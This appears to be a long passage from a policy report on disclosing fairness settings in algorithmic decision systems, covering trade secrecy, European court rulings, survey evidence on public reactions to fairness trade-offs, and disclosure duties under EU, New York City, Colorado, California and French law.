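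Some fairness information has commercial value. If a lender spends months finding a set of features that narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy, competitors could quickly copy it once it was published. A duty to publish such features might therefore lead every lender to wait for someone else to do the search. The lender could instead publish the gap before and after the search and the number of models it tried, and show the features only to an auditor. Cryptographic proofs may also let a developer demonstrate some facts about a model without revealing it.

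Disclosing separate cut-offs for each group can help competitors find customers. If a lender reveals that it approves people in group A with at least an 80% chance of repaying and people in group B with at least a 75% chance, a competitor can advertise to people in group B with a 73% chance. The lender would probably rather keep its cut-offs secret, but it loses only customers it had already refused, who may now get a loan.

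Cofone and Strandburg argue that trade secrecy benefits the public mainly by letting innovators recover what they spent. That benefit does not apply to software that a government builds for itself, since taxpayers have already paid for it. It also matters little when an agency orders a custom system at a price that covers development. It matters most for products that a company develops at its own risk and sells to many customers.

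Competitors can normally uncover a trade secret by buying the product and taking it apart, which limits how long the secret lasts. They cannot do this with most decision systems, because each applicant sees only one decision and only the deployer sees them all. The secret can therefore last much longer than the developer needs to recover its investment. Secrecy also makes it hard for buyers to tell a good system from a bad one. Publishing a trade-off curve might lose a developer sales, but the market is working as it should if buyers leave because they can see that another product is better.

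### Two court rulings

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her little and claimed the rest was a trade secret. According to the information it did give her, her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

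The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so simply handing over a complex formula is not enough, and the company does not have to disclose the full algorithm. It might be sufficient to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. (This is close to what a would-be gamer wants to know, but the judges did not discuss gaming.)

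If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The Court of Justice held that Austria could not have a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. It did not order Dun & Bradstreet to release anything. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

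The judgment does not mention fairness settings, but its reasoning probably covers some of them. Suppose someone in A's lowest band asks the training programme how different data would have changed the result. To answer honestly, the programme would have to say that a member of B with the same score would have had a 28% chance of a place. A company could more easily leave out a tolerance or a value of λ, which is less directly connected to how any one person's data was used. The right also covers only fully automated decisions, and the explanation goes to the person concerned, not to the public.

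The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, the government software that decides whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. According to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, about 5 million households were expected to receive the discount when it began in 2009, and all recipients had to register again by the end of 2018 so that BOSCO could reassess them. Civio, an organisation that monitors public bodies, said it had found that the software wrongly rejected some widows, and it asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

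In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) overturned those decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the source code. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the parameters of the code, so a general description of the software was not enough to check that it followed the law. The court gave the state's intellectual property less weight because the government had created BOSCO for a public task and was not competing in a market. It added that the government could reduce any remaining risk by making Civio promise not to share the code or use it for other purposes.

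The government had also argued that hackers could use the code to access applicants' personal data. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that releasing code can make a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But this is true of all software, so if it were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain any code. The judges thought that outside scrutiny might also make the software safer. The security argument is even weaker for a fairness metric or a tolerance, because neither gives a hacker anything to attack.

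BOSCO checks applicants against fixed legal criteria. It makes no predictions and has no fairness setting. But the point about parameters would apply equally to a government system that used a different cut-off for each group. The judges also mentioned discriminatory bias as one reason for transparency. That system's code would reveal the cut-offs but probably not why officials had chosen them.

Civio (2025) says that the ruling now applies to any program that public bodies use to make decisions about citizens. That claim goes further than the judgment, which holds that transparency may sometimes require access to source code and leaves courts to weigh the interests in each case. The judgment also does not settle what happens when a government buys its software from a private company, whose intellectual property would presumably be given more weight.

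*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article in a Spanish law journal, goes further and argues that public bodies' algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. On that view, a benefits agency could not keep its tolerance secret, just as it could not enforce an unpublished rule. The argument does not extend to private lenders or employers, which could still claim a trade secret and leave a court or regulator to decide whether the claim was valid.

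## How do people react when they are told?

Most people who learn about a fairness setting will not try to game it, but they may resent it or lose trust in the organisation that uses it. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly through surveys about invented systems, in which participants lose nothing by answering wrongly. Most participants were American: 23 of the 39 studies that Starke, Baleis and colleagues reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) took place in the United States alone.

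### Which trade-offs do people prefer?

Early experiments tested which kind of equality matters most to people. In *Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) had 502 online workers compare two models for deciding who gets bail. Each model equalised one measure between Black and white defendants but left a gap in another. When the choice was between equal rates of wrongly denied bail and equal accuracy, about 55% preferred the first and about 16% the second. Most other comparisons showed no clear preference. In nine of the twelve versions, at least 24% of participants favoured each model, so either choice would have displeased many people. Each version had only about 42 participants, too few to detect a modest preference.

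Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used a different method in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* and got a different answer. They showed online workers two equally accurate algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the actual outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After asking each worker up to 20 such questions, they worked out which of four fairness metrics best matched that person's answers. Demographic parity, which ignores whether the predictions were right, was the best match for 80 of the 100 people who judged crime predictions and 73 of the 100 who judged skin cancer predictions.

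Participants may have chosen demographic parity because it is the easiest metric to see at a glance. To check, the researchers calculated all four metrics for another 20 participants in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the cancer scenario. The sample was also 74% liberal.

Neither experiment asked people to give up overall accuracy for equality. When researchers do ask, people usually choose accuracy. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between pairs of decision makers, some human and some automated, for bail or bank loans. This was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random to measure how much each one affects people's choices. The features were the rate of crime or loan default and the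 shares of white and minority defendants or applicants who were wrongly jailed or turned down. The gap between those two shares had the least influence. In the bail scenario, respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap only as much as cutting both error rates by three points. The ranking was the same across racial groups and political parties.

Respondents still gave more weight to errors against minority defendants than to errors against white ones. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 30% of minority defendants and 20% of white defendants. Bansak and Paulson estimate that lowering the minority rate to 20% would raise the judge's chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points. Closing the gap by raising the white rate to 30% would lower that chance by about 4 points. Respondents seem to have objected less to equality than to achieving it by wrongly jailing more white defendants. They also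 had to work out the gap themselves, which probably reduced its influence on their choices.

The newest survey found strong support for accuracy, but it gave respondents an extreme choice. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans, about half of whom chose between fairness and accuracy. Of that half, 80% favoured accuracy for prison sentences, 78% for medical insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for jobs. The scale ran from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but gave "highly incorrect" results. Favouring brunettes carries none of the history of racial discrimination, and few developers have to choose between strong bias and a system that barely works. Rodolfa and colleagues, for example, reduced large disparities with almost no loss of accuracy.

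Participants favored fairness more often when they weighed it against other goals. In the hiring scenario, 76% put fairness ahead of protecting people from an employee who might discover whether their sensitive data was used to train the system.

People also split more evenly when they can see a realistic range of options. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants explored the trade-off curve for predicting reoffending. Of these participants, 21.8% chose the model with the smallest racial or gender gap, and 16.8% chose the model with the fewest errors. Among those who chose a model in between, more leaned towards a smaller gap than towards fewer errors. A developer who publishes such a curve can therefore expect objections both from people who want a smaller gap and from people who want fewer errors.

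### Does an adjustment raise or lower trust?

People's reactions depend on what kind of adjustment they think was made. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read that an algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. Others read that it prioritised groups that had historically faced discrimination, or groups that had historically been favoured. For comparison, the rest read nothing about how it treated different groups.

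In both experiments, participants rated the algorithm that treated groups alike as fairer than the one with no description, and supported it more. They rated the algorithm that prioritised disadvantaged groups as less fair than the undescribed one. In the hiring experiment, they also thought it less objective, though still better than one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, they rated these two equally badly.

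These averages combine groups that disagreed. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated an algorithm that prioritised disadvantaged groups about as highly as one that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it about as low as one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, the clearest division was by race. Participants who were not white trusted and supported the algorithm that prioritised disadvantaged groups more than white participants did. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment. The divisions were fairly small. The type of algorithm explained roughly 14% to 24% of the variation in ratings, whereas differences in how political or racial groups reacted to it explained 2% to 3%.

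The training programme's lottery resembles the algorithm that people disagreed about, because only members of B can enter it. Publishing the reason might not help much. Lima and colleagues told some participants about past and continuing discrimination before describing the algorithm, and this had no significant effect on their ratings. But those participants read only a general account of injustice, whereas readers of the programme's notice would learn how large the gap would have been without the adjustment and how many people the adjustment helped.

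Resistance to using group identity also seems to depend on what its use achieves. Many respondents in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* said they preferred algorithms that ignore group identity, but no longer insisted on this when ignoring it harmed marginalised groups. The effect was about as large among computer scientists and lawyers as among the general public. In an earlier study that Harrison and colleagues describe, support for using race in a prediction rose from 17% to 42% when people learned that it would improve accuracy. A developer who discloses that a system uses ethnicity, but not what this achieves, therefore leaves out the information most likely to change people's minds.

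Being willing to use a system is different from thinking it fair. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems that might judge them. Each person made eight choices. The table shows how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen, on average.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
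|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued transparency, but they valued a human decision or a lower error rate about twice as much. They were also choosing the promise of an explanation without reading one, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to learning that a lottery had favoured someone else. Nearly 8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it, so an employer that judges acceptance of its system by counting applications could easily be wrong.

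### Does more detail help?

The best-known evidence that transparency can go too far comes from a real online course. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students whose classmates had graded their essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. One group of students saw only the final grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third received the explanation plus the original grades and details of the calculation.

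Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but the explanation helped. The extra detail undid that benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust. This experiment is closer to a fairness disclosure than most, because it involved a real adjustment that affected real people. But the extra detail also showed students how much their classmates had disagreed, which might have damaged trust even in a short message, so the result is weak evidence for a general limit on how much people should be told.

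Later studies suggest that understanding and trust are largely separate. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on university admissions in which better explanations improved people's understanding of an algorithm without increasing their trust in it. In the paper's own experiment, 80 people judged which facts about a person an algorithm should use, and they approved fewer when they saw the data in a scatterplot than when they read a written summary. A developer could therefore change how people react by changing only how the facts are presented.

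Yu and colleagues tested how well people understood the trade-offs between actual fairness settings, with and without an interface for exploring them. Participants who saw no interface answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for those who used a diagram and 65.6% for those who used a text version. The difference between the diagram and the text was not statistically significant. People's ratings of their own understanding barely differed between the groups. Even those who saw no interface rated theirs at about 5.3 out of 7, so many people who need an explanation may not realise it.

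After using one of the interfaces, 22.3% of participants trusted the algorithm's predictions more and 25.1% trusted them less. Among people who only answered the questions, 30% changed their level of trust, so some of the change came from just thinking about the subject. Several participants gained trust because they understood the trade-offs better. One participant who lost trust complained that "the parameters can be adjusted to create almost any type of results".

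### When distrust is deserved

If a lender wrongly rejects twice as many qualified women as men, and applicants trust it less when they find out, the disclosure has worked. A fall in trust counts against disclosure only when the system did not deserve it, so a better test is whether disclosure helps people tell good systems from bad ones. The figures from Yu and colleagues cannot show whether it does, because every participant explored models for the same prediction task.

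People's initial trust may be a poor guide to whether a system is fair. Van Berkel and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, who told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they would receive a valuable qualification. The decisions were actually random. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when the decision was in their favour, even when they knew the algorithm was severely biased against other groups. Someone who gets a loan may therefore trust a lender they would have considered unfair if they had been refused.

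*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested this more directly, with some models that used a protected trait and others that discriminated indirectly through a proxy (a fact closely linked to that trait). People who generally trusted AI tended to rate the indirect models as fairer, which suggests that they missed the bias. Telling participants about the bias weakened this tendency. For models that used the trait directly, explanations and disclosures mostly left trust unchanged, although explanations made people less likely to feel that the system worked well.

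Disclosure can also make people distrust a system without good reason. The participant who complained about adjustable parameters was right that they exist, but every system with a cut-off has them. If one lender publishes its adjustment and another says nothing, applicants may wrongly assume that the second has made no similar choices. Participants in the experiments by Lima and colleagues found the undescribed algorithm fairer than the one that prioritised disadvantaged groups. A lender that discloses voluntarily could therefore lose customers to a less fair competitor, which gives it a reason to drop the adjustment or not disclose it.

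### What publication does to developers

Evidence about how organisations respond comes mainly from cases where results were published by group, or from other fields. In one encouraging case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests in 2018 showing that face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

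The comparison suggests that public embarrassment works, though the companies may have differed in other ways. The companies also faced an easier problem than a lender whose applicant groups have unequal base rates, because they could become more accurate for everyone. Outsiders published the figures, so the companies could not avoid embarrassment by declining to measure.

In 2006, Denmark began requiring firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022) that the law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13%, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay. A developer under pressure to publish a better impact ratio might likewise lower the selection rate of the favored group instead of raising the rate for others.

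Organisations can also improve a published figure by changing whom they deal with. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues found that providers responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. The training programme's recruiters could do something similar by persuading 219 people in B's lowest band not to apply. B's selection rate would then rise from 50% to 64% and the impact ratio would reach 0.8, without a lottery or any extra places for B.

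These disclosures all concern results, but an experiment on financial advice comes closer to the disclosure of a choice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to reveal this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who could hide it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A developer who has published a wide tolerance might feel similarly free to use all of it, though this is speculation because a fairness setting is not a conflict of interest.

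Interviews with practitioners help explain why some firms might stop measuring fairness. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Some had access to no personal data at all, while others worked under laws that required them to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Where measurement is voluntary, a firm that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to measure. In earlier interviews with 35 practitioners, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues found that teams often learned about fairness problems from customer complaints or news coverage, which suggests that many were not looking very hard for them.

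None of these studies observed a developer adopting or dropping a fairness adjustment because it would have to publish the adjustment. They do suggest publishing the number of applicants from each group alongside an impact ratio. A reader could then see whether the training programme's ratio had improved only because fewer people from B had applied.

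## What do existing accountability and audit laws require?

Developers may have to record a fairness setting for someone else to read even if they never publish it. Laws on decision systems differ on whether anyone must record the fairness choice, whether the record must include the trade-offs, who may read it and when the duty applies. European law requires the fullest record, while New York City's law makes more of the results public.

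### The EU's technical file

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to high-risk systems, a category that covers most software for decisions about jobs, credit, education and welfare. The training programme's model would qualify, because it helps decide who gets into vocational training. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) must write a technical file before such a system goes on sale or into use, and keep it up to date.

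The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what goes into the file. Under point 2(b), the developer describes the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, how much its parameters matter, and "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under other points, the developer provides the metrics used to test for discriminatory effects, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and a record of later changes.

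If the managers had built the 28% lottery into their system, they would have to record it in the file as a design choice and give a reason. It is less certain whether the lottery also counts as a trade-off, because the clause covers trade-offs made to comply with the Act, and the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. The Act does require developers to look for bias in their data, reduce any that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A developer who gave up accuracy to reduce that kind of bias has clearly traded one requirement against another. But managers who held a lottery only to help B could argue that the trade-off clause does not apply to them.

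The file may not show how much the choice reduced accuracy. Annex IV requires a description of the decision about the trade-off but prescribes no way to measure it, so an undemanding official might accept "we accepted a modest loss of accuracy to improve the balance between groups". The test reports would show that the system gets 71.2% of decisions right with the lottery. They would show that it gets 74.0% right without the lottery only if the managers had tested that version too and kept the report.

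The duty also falls on the developer alone. If the programme had bought its model from a software company and added the lottery itself, the company's file would not cover the lottery. The programme would have to write its own file only if the lottery counted as a substantial modification of the system.

### Who can read the file

The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand the file, and the developer must keep it available to them for ten years. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it when they need it for their work. All of them must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act gives applicants, journalists and competitors no right to see the file.

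Officials don't have to read the file before the system goes into use, either. Napolitano points out that most developers of systems for employment, credit, education and welfare assess their own compliance, with no outside audit beforehand, and can declare that a system is not high-risk. A poorly chosen tolerance could therefore go unquestioned for years until someone complained.

The public instead gets a database, where developers of most high-risk systems must register the system's name, its purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and whether it is still on the market. Except for systems used in policing and migration, they must also upload the instructions for use, which may be the most useful part. These must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. An applicant to the training programme might learn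 from them that 71.2% of the system's decisions are correct, or even that the figure differs between A and B. But the entry would not have to mention the target of 0.8, the board's reasons for it or the options the managers rejected.

### Tolerances fixed before testing

The EU AI Act contains little detail on how to test for bias and leaves that to technical standards. European standards bodies are drafting one, prEN 18283. If the European Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Developers don't have to follow the standard, but if they don't, Annex IV requires them to describe in detail how they met those requirements.

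The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it acknowledges that a system cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once. The developer identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected traits in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk. The developer must also set the tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the technical file.

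Fixing the tolerance first stops a developer from measuring a ratio of 0.74 and then deciding that 0.7 was acceptable all along. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a system has to be shown to be acceptable instead of being presumed so. This can matter as much as the tolerance itself. Suppose the training programme sets a tolerance of 0.8 and tests its system on 1,000 people from each group, at 95% confidence. The 28% lottery, with a ratio of exactly 0.8, would fail, because a true ratio of 0.77 could easily produce the same result by chance. The programme would need a 34% lottery to pass. If the system only had to avoid being proved unacceptable, a 22% lottery would do. With 100 people from each group in the test, the burden of proof would push the lottery up to 46%. (The draft may handle the statistics differently, but any rule of this kind is harder on developers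 with little data.)

The bias profile would be the most complete record of a fairness choice that any of these laws requires. Developers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so the training programme could pass without checking whether the 140 lottery winners finished the course. As Napolitano describes it, the profile also has no entry for lost accuracy, so whether developers must disclose that loss would still depend on the vaguer wording of Annex IV.

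Developers also have considerable say in what to test for and how large a gap is too large, but they then have to keep to their decisions. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that the draft covers bias that the developer and deployer do not want "according to their specification". The draft also covers bias from "algorithm design choices" as well as from data, which would include a badly chosen fairness penalty.

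### A later start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The regulation that did so, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products.

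Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. Modulos, which sells compliance software, notes that a high-risk system on the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use, but it has no fixed end for others. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in November 2027 for years without its developer writing the file.

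It is unclear whether changing a fairness setting would end the exemption. Lowering the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.7 might mean editing one number, but in the training programme it would cut the lottery from 28% to 12%, and 80 people in B's lowest band would lose their places. If regulators count such an edit as a significant design change, some developers will have a reason to keep old settings even when they are bad.

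The Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This change could improve fairness records. European developers have often said that privacy law stops them from collecting data on traits such as ethnicity, and without that data they can't calculate an impact ratio for ethnic groups.

### What individuals can ask for

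Unlike the AI Act, which regulates products, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on the people whose data is used. An organisation that makes fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects must tell the people concerned and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. It should do this when it collects their data, and they can ask for the information again later. The Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet that this information must include an explanation they can understand.

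The GDPR's limit to fully automated decisions excludes many systems, but fewer than it once seemed to. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency is therefore not exempt just because a bank employee formally makes the final decision. Under the AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision that used a high-risk system can also ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human made the decision.

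Neither right clearly covers fairness settings. An honest explanation to a rejected applicant from A would include the lottery, but it could leave out a tolerance or a value of λ. The GDPR also requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. That assessment could well cover bias, but organisations do not have to publish it.

### New York City publishes the result

New York City's Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach to the AI Act. It requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish the results (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Employers must also tell candidates about the tools. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

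The published summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it posts the figure, although it may still be sued under discrimination law.

Readers of an audit learn how large the gap is but not whether anyone tried to change it. Suppose the training programme were an employer. Its audit would show selection rates of 80% and 64% and an impact ratio of 0.8 whether it used the 28% lottery or the better entrance test for B, even though the lottery makes the system less accurate and the test makes it more accurate. Levelling down would produce selection rates of 62.5% and 50%, so a reader could at least recognise it.

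Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges for itself how much weight its recruiters give a score, and an outsider can't tell from a website why an employer has posted nothing.

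New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's complaint handling and its reviews.

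According to the comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble spotting violations when an employer neither disclosed that it used AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they did not know to complain. A duty to publish fairness settings would be even harder to enforce, because even applicants who know about the tool cannot tell whether it has a fairness setting.

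The city has agreed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. It has not extended the law to require disclosure of the reasons behind the numbers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a published study of how such tools affect employees. The study could produce better evidence, but the law places no new disclosure duty on employers.

### Colorado's two acts

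In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it, and to post a summary of how they managed such risks on their websites. The attorney general could have demanded the documents, but the public could not have obtained them through an open-records request. A later bill in the Colorado General Assembly repeats these developer duties.

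The 2024 act did not require developers to disclose a tolerance or how much accuracy was lost. But a developer that had added a fairness penalty could hardly have described its efforts to reduce discrimination without mentioning the penalty.

Colorado's original AI act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April and the governor signed a replacement in May (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also attacked Colorado's law. Another law firm, Davis Polk, calls the new duties on developers "decidedly narrower" than the old duty of care.

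The text bears this out. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its output
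- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs in order to inform people about decisions.

The list includes no fairness metric, bias test or trade-off. A known gap between groups might count as a known risk, but a developer that had never measured the gap would have nothing to report. Developers may also withhold trade secrets, and they do not have to disclose anything to the public.

However, the act may require developers to report a change to a fairness setting that they never had to disclose. Developers must notify deployers of any "material update", which includes changes to "model parameters" and "default settings" that are likely to affect the system's output in a way that matters for its intended use. They must also give notice of changes in how they reduce risks. Suppose a company trains a credit model to keep the impact ratio above 0.8 and sells it to a bank in January without mentioning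 that figure. If the company lowers the figure to 0.7 in March and the model approves noticeably fewer people from one group, it has to tell the bank about an update. The bank could then learn that something had changed without knowing what the old setting was.

People who apply for a job or a loan learn less than the deployer does. The deployer must disclose before the decision that it uses such a system, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. They can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though the deployer only has to offer reconsideration where it is "commercially reasonable". The act doesn't apply to advertising, so a platform that showed ads for mechanics' jobs mainly to men wouldn't have to explain why.

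The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the act took effect, and considered going further than the act. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether developers should disclose any tests they had run, with the methods and results, and whether they should have to say so if they had run none. Having to admit that they had run no tests would remove much of the advantage of not testing. But the draft published with the notice, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included neither requirement. It did say that developers should explain how to adjust a system to reduce its known risks, which could cover a fairness setting that the deployer controls.

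The draft set stricter rules for individual explanations. A deployer could not just cite its "internal standards or policies", and if a score was a main reason for the decision, the deployer had to reveal it. One example is a tenant charged a larger deposit because a system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. If this rule applied to the training programme, a rejected applicant from A would learn their score but might not learn about the lottery, because the managers could say that the low score was the main reason.

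Business groups thought even this went too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to reconstruct a model, and that deployers should reveal only the kinds of data behind a score. A single score reveals very little about a model, though thousands might reveal a good deal. The Chamber also asked Colorado to exempt tools that only apply criteria people have set in advance, such as fixed cut-offs. That could exempt some of the most clearly hand-tuned systems, including a points scheme with a different cut-off for each group.

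Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, violators usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement, unless they broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time job. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. It would therefore probably not prioritize a case about an incomplete account of a model's limitations.

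### California's parameters

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with revenue of roughly $28 million or more, and only to systems that substantially replace human decisions. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a system falls outside the rules if a trained person with authority to change the result reviews the output along with other relevant information. Colorado's act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and includes systems that only assist a human.

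People learn more where California's rules do apply. Before using the system, a business must tell them which kinds of personal data affect the output, how the business uses that output and what part humans play. In many cases it must also let them choose another process or appeal to a human. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their data. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this includes the parameters and their own result.

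This is one of the few American rules that could cover a fairness setting, because it uses the word "parameters". A separate cut-off for each group seems to qualify, since it helps to produce a person's result. The weight λ on a fairness penalty probably does not, because it is used earlier, in training. If so, two lenders could reach the same approval rates, one with group cut-offs and the other with a fairness penalty, and only the first would have to disclose its setting. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets.

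California also requires two kinds of internal record. Under its privacy rules, a business must assess the risks of an automated decision system. The assessment must cover the system's logic and the assumptions behind it, and the state's privacy agency can demand to see it. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, including data used to customise a system for the employer. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a fairness choice, but neither set of rules requires the business to state what it chose or what it gave up.

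### France publishes the rule itself

France comes closest to requiring what the other laws leave out, but only for the public sector. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires public bodies to publish online the rules that define the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals. Bodies with fewer than 50 staff and the smallest local authorities are exempt. The requirement predates the British and Dutch algorithm registers and covers the rules themselves, whereas a register may only describe the tool.

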